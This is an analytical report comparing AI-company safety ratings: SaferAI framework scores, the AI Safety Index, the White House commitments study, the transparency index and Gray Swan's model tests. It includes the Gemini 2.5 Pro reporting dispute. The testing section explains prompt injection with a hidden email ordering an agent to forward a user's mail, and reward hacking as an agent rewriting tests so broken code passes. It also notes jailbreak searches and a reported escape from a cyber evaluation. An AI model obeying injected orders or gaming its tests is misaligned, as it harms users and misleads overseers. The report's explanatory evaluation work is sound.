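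The pattern is different for loss of control, where the median score for measures against it is 6 percent and several companies describe research instead of making commitments. Google DeepMind, for instance, says it is "actively researching approaches" to models that could reason their way around human oversight. The science may be too immature for a rule, but a company could still commit to a date for reviewing the science, or to what it will do if a model reaches the threshold first.

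### Google's 20 percent

TIME reported SaferAI's July 2025 scores for five frontier developers: Anthropic had 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Campos attributed Google's score to its lack of solid commitments, and Google DeepMind objected that the rating left out some of its safety efforts.

The objection is accurate, and SaferAI had recently made it more accurate by narrowing what it scored. Its first ratings, in October 2024, covered everything a company published, including system cards and research, and Google came second. The next edition covered only frameworks, and OpenAI overtook Google. A company that was strong in research could fall in the ranking because of that change alone, so Google's fall is weak evidence that its safety work got worse.

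Scores on individual criteria are a better test of Campos's explanation. Google does well on several of the more technical criteria. It has the highest score for linking its thresholds to the safeguards they require and ties for the highest on the range of risks it covers. It was also the only company to set graded thresholds for misalignment.

Google gets 12 percent on governance, the third-lowest score of the twelve. It scores zero for having a named owner for each risk, a management risk committee, an executive risk officer, a board risk committee, incident escalation procedures and protection for staff who speak up. It gets 10 percent on halting development if safeguards fall short, while the other four frontier developers get 50 percent.

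If Google had Anthropic's governance score and kept its own scores in the other categories, its total would be about 30 percent, so governance accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap between the two companies. Campos was right that Google promised little, but the missing promises are mostly about who decides and who can object. Better safety research would not have supplied them, because executives would have had to give up some of their own discretion.

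Google published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared it with version 2.0 and found it less specific in several places.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the argument that a model is safe | "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
| Evidence from monitoring after release | Four named sources, including misuse incidents and continued testing | No named sources |
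| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example a doubling of 2020–2024 rates | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Thresholds for cyberattacks | Two, with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Bodies that review risk | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| Rivals' conduct | No provision on added risk | Google may justify a release by comparing its added risk with competitors' |

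The last row is a competitor clause. Google had already moved in that direction in an earlier revision, which made its safeguards depend on industry-wide adoption, removed version 1.0's target date for implementation, and replaced a fixed schedule of evaluations with "regular" ones.

Google's total was 20 percent both before and after version 3.0, even though that rewrite made the policy noticeably harder to hold Google to. The changes in the table lowered its scores on four criteria, which together carry about 7 percent of the weight. Even a loss of 25 points on each would have lowered the total by less than 2 points, and gains elsewhere may have offset that.

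The paper is also inconsistent about this case. Its summary of Google still lists the three named councils as a strength, although they no longer appear in version 3.0 and the score for the relevant criterion is only 10 percent.

### Wording and conduct

A company could raise its score to 54 percent without making anything safer, by copying the best clauses from its rivals' frameworks into its own. Stelling and colleagues rank Meta above Google DeepMind, which they attribute to Meta's more explicit promises on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. They also point to Google's frequent use of optional phrasing. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which also considers research and testing, reverses that order, with a C for Google and a D+ for Meta.

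The scorers judged what companies had written and saw no implementation, which the descriptions on the scale can obscure. The description for 75 percent says "implementation appears thorough", and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained 100 percent as meaning that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. Amazon has by far the highest score for protecting models against theft, 74 percent, because it gives nearly three pages of detail, including the names of its encryption standards. Another company might protect its models better but not say how, since a detailed account of its defences would also help thieves.

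SaferAI's main argument for scoring frameworks rather than all publications is that only frameworks formally commit companies to continuing a practice. A research paper or system card might record something a company did once. For example, Stelling and colleagues ask whether Anthropic should get credit today for its 2022 work on open-ended red-teaming if its current policy doesn't mention it, since the company may have abandoned the experiment. They add that scoring all publications would favour large companies that publish a lot.

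They also accept that a company with strong internal practices and a thin framework will score too low, and that one with a detailed framework and poor follow-through will score too high. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025. It still shares the top score for promising to tell the public about its risks. The method also doesn't measure the quality of what a company promises. A precise threshold can be far too high, and an annual audit can be done by an incompetent auditor.

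The defence holds if the score is meant to measure what outsiders can hold a company to. The score is at best indirect evidence of whether the company is safe, though it may become better evidence as the penalties for false promises increase. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A company that copied its rivals' best clauses would then be taking a legal risk. But if a careful company responded to the law by writing less, its score would fall even though its conduct stayed the same.

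### A rubric that asks whether a framework would work

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, had proposed grading more than a framework's wording. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out seven criteria and 21 indicators, with a grade from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard") for each criterion. The criteria are in three groups, which cover whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it (effectiveness), whether the company would follow it (adherence), and whether outsiders could be confident of both (assurance).

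SaferAI averages its dimensions, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. xAI, for example, gets 5 percent for risk treatment and still finishes level with NVIDIA. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggest that a grader might multiply instead:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Suppose one framework scores 0.8 for effectiveness, 0.2 for adherence and 0.5 for assurance, and another scores 0.5 for all three. Both average 0.5, but multiplying the scores with equal weights of 1 gives the first 0.08 and the second 0.125. The first gets less because the company will probably ignore its policy, and even an excellent policy doesn't protect people if it is ignored. A zero on any of the three makes the whole result zero.

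The weights in this formula can't make some headings count for more than others, which was their purpose. Because the formula is a product, the three weights combine into a single number that multiplies every company's result equally. Doubling the weight on adherence doubles all the scores and leaves the ranking unchanged. To make adherence count for more, a grader would have to raise it to a power, for example by squaring it.

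Stelling and colleagues point out that the rubric was proposed without being applied to any company. They expect that a framework which does well on their 65 criteria would also do well on broader rubrics like this one. That is plausible for effectiveness and assurance, since SaferAI's criteria cover safeguards, audits and disclosure in detail, but doubtful for adherence. A framework can make compliance more likely by providing for audits and protecting staff who report violations, but a grader would also need to know how the company had behaved when a promise became inconvenient.

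Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung thought that governments should ultimately make this judgment, with help from academics and civil society, and that companies should not "grade their own homework". A government could demand internal records that SaferAI has no power to obtain.

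## Checking promises, disclosure and model behaviour

SaferAI's scores leave out whether companies keep their promises. To find that out, a rater has to look at what they do.

### Promises and conduct

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the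 rest by discussion.

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Sharing information with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
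| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% |

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic comes from the three indicators in the last row, which covers areas such as AI for climate research and training for workers. Without them, Anthropic would have 24 of 27 points and OpenAI 23. The row on marking AI-generated content is also misleading, because companies that make no audio or images automatically got all four points, the same number that Apple, which does make them, got in the entire study.

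Wang and colleagues identify the security of model weights as the weakest commitment. They report its average score as 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their results, but it ranks last either way. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has all three points in the table of scores but is listed in the text among eleven companies with none.

A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A point doesn't always mean much either. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would probably have done anyway to attract customers. The scores therefore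 can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

Two of the indicators concern the gap between research and authority. Most companies got the point for advancing AI safety research, but only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, for instance by making the teams' assessments part of the pre-launch process. In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they compared six companies' policies with 42 practices that the UK government recommended (*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*). All six companies met the recommendation to do safety research, but only Anthropic had published a policy on how it would scale safely. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the research recommendation was too vague. Since every company met it, it also can't be used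 to distinguish good research from bad.

Two organisations tracked the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul to publish by 10 February 2025. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signatories. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, applied a stricter standard in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and found that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every component of the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project named Meta, xAI and Mistral among those that fell short. METR's list included a framework for Meta, a draft for xAI and nothing for Mistral, so counting documents would have missed some of the failures.

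AI Lab Watch scored companies on the actions that its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought they should take to prevent a catastrophe, whether or not they had promised to take them. He looked for public evidence of each action. He rebuilt the scorecard in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September. The table gives his scores in seven categories.

| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
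|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 70% | 52% | 35% | 25% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 44% | 29% | 34% | 6% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Preventing misuse | 14% | 4% | 9% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for models that scheme | 4% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
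| Security | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Six of the seven companies got their highest score for safety research, which fits the claim that research is ahead of everything else. But Stein-Perlman set a different standard for each category. For security, he wanted companies to prepare for top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, so a low security score doesn't mean that a company neglects security compared with research.

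Comparing companies within a category avoids this problem. Google DeepMind came second in safety research and first in planning, security and preparing for models that scheme, but only fourth in sharing information on risks.

The percentages are one person's judgment. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers". When a commenter asked why the site had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute.

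### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and let anyone use it for free, but published no safety results with it. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that the announcement didn't contain the word "safety".

Google had made at least three relevant promises, as Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, set out in Fortune:

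- At the White House in July 2023, it promised to publish reports on major public releases of models more powerful than the frontier at the time. The reports were to include safety evaluations, important limitations and the results of adversarial testing.
- In October 2023, it signed up to a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, which also calls for public reports on capabilities and limitations.
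- In Seoul in May 2024, it repeated the promise to report, and agreed to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing risks.

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether it had given the model to the British or American government institutes for testing.

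Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after releasing the model. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, but only one such report for each family of models. It also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, including one "coming soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". It lacked, for example, detailed results from attempts to make the model give instructions for biological weapons. Bankston thought that Google either hadn't finished its tests or had decided to withhold the results until the full release. A Google spokesperson said any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments was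 "inaccurate".

Google appears to have published the longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

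Google's pledges to publish, as Fortune quoted them, set no deadline, so a late report could satisfy their wording. But a late report would do little to help people who wanted to know the risks before using the model. Labels such as "experimental" and "preview" also let a company choose when a release counts as deployment. To remove that choice, the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable.

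The complaint about outside testing is stronger. Google had agreed to explain how outsiders took part, but in April it wouldn't say whether the British institute had tested the model. In an August statement, it named the institute but didn't say when the tests took place, so it is still unclear whether they came before the release.

Other companies had similar lapses that spring. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". In each case the company decided which releases its promise covered, or how much it had to report.

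### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their AI models. Its indicators cover what goes into a model (such as training data, computing power and energy), the model itself, and what happens after release. They include many matters on which companies have promised nothing.

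The researchers asked 23 companies for reports on their practices. Seven of the 13 companies they scored wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the evidence themselves with help from AI agents, whose findings they reviewed by hand.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
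| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They usually published safety tests, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

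Part of the rise and fall in the average comes from changes in method. In 2024, companies could disclose new information in the reports they wrote for the index, and did so on an average of 16.6 indicators. For 2025, Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added companies, including low-scoring xAI. But disclosure also fell in some cases. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Among companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

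A company can score well on transparency without being safe, because Wan and colleagues give points for disclosing a fact, whatever the fact is. The company with the virology test could publish its full method, report that its model beat the virologists, and then release the model without safeguards. It would deserve the same credit for disclosing the test as a company that disclosed the same information but held its model back. Many of the indicators, such as those on energy use and data workers' pay, also have little to do with catastrophic risk.

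IBM's 95 points illustrate the difference. According to METR's list, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. Wang and colleagues gave it no points for red-teaming or the security of its weights. IBM may have less need of such measures if its models are less capable than those at the frontier, but its transparency score doesn't measure capability either. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places for transparency, perhaps because business customers ask where a model's training data came from.

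Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the middle group (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very high one. If so, a company's researchers could have plenty to publish while its leaders see no reason to go beyond the average.

The index and the White House study are not fully independent. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both, and the study's method came from the index. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and Bommasani reviewed his contributions.

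### Testing the models themselves

A rater that runs its own tests doesn't have to rely on what companies publish. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker to compare models on 17 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover the behaviour of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), including manipulative design, ideological bias, prompt injection and reward hacking.

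Prompt injection attacks an agent through the material it reads. NIST, the US standards agency, describes attackers who hide instructions in emails, websites or code. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise their inbox, and one email might contain an order to forward all the others to a stranger. An agent that obeys the order has failed the test, and the user may never find out.

Reward hacking is when a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. It can happen without an attacker. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix some software until it passes its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests so that the broken software passes.

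The tracker's results differ enormously between models, according to the news site iAfrica, which summarised TechCrunch's report:

| Test | Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Google Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| | Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |
| Reward hacking, across 25 scenarios | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
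| | xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| | Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google had the two best results on prompt injection and one of the worst on reward hacking, but these results come from different models. The reward hacking score belongs to Flash, Google's faster and cheaper line, and doesn't show that Argon cheats as often. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on reward hacking, so Argon can't have ranked higher than eighth, but its score could still be far better than Flash's 62.8 percent.

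Small gaps between the models also deserve caution. OpenAI leads Anthropic on reward hacking by 3.3 percentage points. The 25 scenarios are weighted equally, so a model that failed one every time would lose 4 points. A single unusual scenario could therefore account for OpenAI's whole lead, but not for the difference between Anthropic's models and Grok.

Even the best results on prompt injection leave room for an attacker who keeps trying. If Argon's 2.3 percent applied independently to each batch of fifteen attacks, someone who tried ten batches would have about a 21 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.977^10). Real attackers might do better, because they learn from their failures. In an earlier Gray Swan contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and no model withstood them all (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

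Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, but it has several ties to the companies it tests. It designed that contest with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes, and it is releasing 12 new benchmarks developed with Nvidia. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board of directors in August 2024.

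Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private red-teaming, and safety training for companies that build open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The tracker's finding that open-weight models are generally easier to manipulate therefore gives those companies a reason to buy from Gray Swan. This doesn't show that the results are biased, and Nvidia's models did badly despite the partnership. But readers have to trust Gray Swan's choice of tests, much as they have to trust what companies report about their own tests.

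Google did worse in another rater's test. The non-profit FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,500 attacks on each of four models to find universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. It found 448 for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A working jailbreak cost about $278 to find on Gemini, while a search costing more than $14,200 found none on the Claude and GPT models. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. A company can defend well against one and poorly against the other, so its apparent safety depends on which test a rater chooses.

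Results from tests like these also go out of date quickly, because each applies to only one version of a model. Outside raters usually test models that companies have already released, so they learn little about the more capable ones that staff may be using internally.

### Google's record under each design

Different assessments could reasonably lead a reader to call Google a leader, an average company or a laggard. In the White House study, it came third of sixteen companies and was the only one with full marks for research on societal risks, the commitment that includes AI safety research. Its transparency score put it in the middle group, well below IBM. In Gray Swan's tests, its models were among the best or the worst, depending on the benchmark.

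The results also describe Google at different times. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three months before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, and Gray Swan tested models released more than a year after it. Even in a new edition of the White House study, a six-page model card published three weeks late could still earn the point for public reporting, because the indicators require a company to show that it reported its safety evaluations but set no deadline.

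## Whether ratings agree, measure safety and change conduct

Raters differ on whether Google leads or lags, but the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's scores mostly put the largest companies in a similar order. Agreement between raters gives readers more reason to trust a result, but how much more depends on how independent the raters are and whether their evidence is about safety.

### How closely the raters agree

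Both raters covered the same five companies in July 2025. The table compares their rankings from that month. It also compares the institute's July 2026 ranking with the one in a later SaferAI paper by Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Index, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Difference | Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, later paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
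| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes these differences in one number. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. For five companies the formula is 1 − 6D/120, where D is the sum of the squared differences. In 2025, D was 6 (1 + 1 + 4), so the correlation was 0.70. In the later comparison, D was 2 and the correlation was 0.90.

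Five companies are too few for either figure to mean much. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those match the institute's 2025 order at least as well as SaferAI's ranking did, so a random ranking would do this well about 12 percent of the time. For the later comparison, the chance is 5 in 120, or about 4 percent.

The rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.90 because Meta and xAI, which the Future of Life Institute had put only 0.07 points apart in December 2025, swapped places in its AI Safety Index. SaferAI's order stayed the same. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores, which accounts for the size of the gaps, barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87. The rise therefore doesn't show that the raters' views converged, either.

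The two ratings also share material. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI did the analysis for the Safety Frameworks domain in the July 2025 edition. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute again used SaferAI's criteria and drew on its evidence, but its own panel did the grading. If we drop that domain and average the other five printed grades, the order of the five companies stays the same in both years, so the shared criteria can't explain all of the agreement. But both raters rely heavily on what companies publish, so a misleading policy could mislead both of them. Readers may not notice the overlap, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* presents the two sets of results side by side.

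Raters can also agree on the order of companies but disagree on how good they are. In 2026 the institute's panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-, one step below the grade for a "robust" framework. SaferAI gave it 34 percent, after calling a score of 35 percent "weak" the year before. The ratings differ partly because the panel graded a newer version of the framework. SaferAI's standard is also higher, because it compares AI companies with industries that have managed severe risks for decades.

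Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record are a useful comparison because they cover many more companies than AI safety ratings do. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six ESG raters and found correlations from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate above 0.9. Credit raters all assess whether a borrower will repay, whereas ESG raters first have to decide what good conduct is.

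Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon attributed 56 percent of the disagreement to measurement, 38 percent to scope, meaning that raters covered different attributes, and only 6 percent to the weights raters used. Measurement differs when, for example, one rater judges a company's treatment of its workers by counting lawsuits and another by staff turnover. Berg and his colleagues also found that a rater's overall opinion of a company influenced its scores on specific categories. The AI Safety Index may have a similar problem, because each reviewer gives a single grade to a whole domain and can base it on a general impression.

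The gap between the AI raters' correlation of about 0.87 and the 0.54 found by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon exaggerates how much better the AI raters agree. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon studied hundreds of companies, many of which were hard to tell apart. Some of the five AI companies are very different from each other, and raters can more easily agree that Anthropic does more than xAI. The AI raters disagree where the companies are closer. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 percent overall and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues argue that the ratings complement each other because they differ in scope. That seems right, but someone who wants to know which company is safer still has to decide which rating's scope is better.

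### What the grades measure

Raters can agree about a company's public documents without agreeing about how safe the company is. They cannot check most of what companies tell them, and a company that follows a practice without disclosing it often gets the same score as one that doesn't follow it.

Stelling and colleagues defend this treatment of silence on the grounds that they chose practices companies ought to document in public. They acknowledge that detailed promises could expose a company to legal liability, but they see that exposure as part of being accountable. Treating silence this way, like scoring only frameworks, suits a measure of accountability better than a measure of safety.

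The Future of Life Institute's way of choosing indicators makes its index better at ranking companies than at measuring danger. In the July 2025 edition, the institute said it looked for subjects on which enough public evidence existed and companies visibly differed. A rater has to do something like this to grade companies at all. But if every company neglected the same precaution and none of them wrote about it, the precaution would probably not become an indicator, and no grade would fall.

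Even published safety tests are hard to interpret. One reviewer of that edition complained that companies usually don't explain how a test relates to the risk it is meant to measure, and had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time". A company can therefore get credit for running more tests than its rivals, even if none of them would detect a dangerous capability. In the 2026 edition, a reviewer called the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Future of Life Institute agrees, and lists harms that its benchmarks miss, such as psychosis associated with AI use and damage to education. It recommends treating the benchmarks as a minimum.

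eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises businesses that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. It considers the index more useful for comparing how suppliers govern themselves than for choosing a product. eWeek also describes an April 2026 assessment from UC Berkeley, which compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with recommended risk management practices and asked for better documentation and controls. Documentation is again a large part of what the assessors examined.

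A stronger check would compare the grades with how models behave. Gray Swan's test results, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, allow a rough version of this. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the two highest grades, also had the lowest rates of reward hacking, and Z.ai, with a D-, was among the worst. But one of Google's models cheated more often than xAI's Grok 4.7, although the institute gave Google a C and xAI an F. The grades are therefore somewhat related to behaviour, but a buyer could not safely predict a model's behaviour from its company's grade.

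Accidents are harder to use as a check. The institute's panel put OpenAI first for Risk Assessment in July 2026, and by August eWeek had reported that OpenAI models escaped from a restricted cyber evaluation. This doesn't show that the panel was wrong, because testing models for dangerous abilities creates more opportunities for a test to go wrong. A company that never runs such tests may have nothing to report. To use accidents as a measure, a rater would need to know how much testing each company does, how capable its models are, and how many accidents it doesn't disclose.

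### Conflicts of interest and companies' objections

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. Axios points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. When it released the 2026 grades, its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

Some of the indicators reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company that tests its models carefully could lose credit for saying that a ban is a mistake. In the 2026 edition the institute also listed OpenAI's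 call for global institutions that could slow development as an example of progress.

The institute replies that it does not decide the grades. It says it chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it lets them decide how much each indicator counts. This is only a partial answer, since the institute also chose the domains and collected the evidence. But the two indicators can't have made much difference. With equal weights, they would make up one-thirtieth of the overall score (2/10 × 1/6), or at most 0.14 points.

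Removing a whole domain is a more demanding test. Information Sharing contains both disputed indicators and another on companies' policy positions. Existential Safety depends most clearly on the institute's view of which risks matter. The table averages the printed 2026 letter grades with and without these domains.

| Company | All six domains | Without Information Sharing | Without Existential Safety |
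|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.98 | 2.26 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.80 | 2.14 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

The companies rank in the same order in every column. But without the Existential Safety domain, Anthropic would have a B-, so the institute could not have reported that no company scored above a C+. The institute's concerns about future AI seem to affect how low the grades are more than which of these companies does best. The calculation can't rule out that the same concerns made reviewers harsher in every domain.

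Other raters have commercial or professional ties to the companies they assess, such as SaferAI's work on G42's framework and Gray Swan's security business. A rater that works with companies might grade its clients leniently, while a campaigning organisation might want low grades to support the case for regulation. SaferAI disclosed its tie to G42, which allows readers to discount that score. It also published its reasons for every score, which is more useful because readers can check whether G42 deserved its third place.

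Mistral, which came last in 2026, objected to the method. The company releases its models as open weights, and it told Axios that businesses using them can add whatever safety controls they need. It also warned that "a handful of companies" could decide in private what was safe for everyone else. Tegmark replied, in an AFP report carried by NDTV, that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and had received no answer to its survey. His reply explains why the institute had less evidence about Mistral but doesn't address the argument about open models.

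Mistral has a point about some indicators. A company can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers, and it has little control over later changes to the model's safeguards. But releasing open weights doesn't prevent a company from testing for dangerous abilities before release, protecting whistleblowers or publishing a safety framework. A company that can't withdraw a model after releasing it has more reason to test it first. At the Seoul summit, Mistral promised to publish a framework, but Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that had not done so.

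Independent scrutiny of open models can also be valuable, as Mistral argued, but a company that releases its model's weights may still disclose little else. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that DeepSeek and Meta both released open models and still scored poorly on Stanford's transparency index. Outsiders could run those models but learned relatively little about how the companies had built them.

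### Whether companies respond to being rated

A rating that measures safety imperfectly could still make companies safer if they change their conduct to get a better grade. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when a poor reputation makes it harder to hire people or deal with regulators.

The best-known evidence comes from environmental ratings. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred American companies around the time that KLD, a rating agency for socially responsible investors, began rating many more of them. The companies had not asked to be rated, so the timing had little to do with their own plans. Chatterji and Toffel compared changes in toxic emissions, which companies must report to the US government. Companies that got poor ratings went on to improve more than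 those that got better ratings or none. Most of the improvement came from companies that were in highly regulated industries or had cheap ways to improve.

This design would be hard to repeat for frontier AI. The raters already cover nearly all of the leading developers, which leaves no good comparison group of unrated companies. Frontier AI also lacks a measure of harm like the emissions data, which every company must report and the rater doesn't produce. The grades are the only long data series for AI companies. The table shows the seven companies that have been in the AI Safety Index since July 2025.

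| Company | July 2025 | Dec. 2025 | July 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
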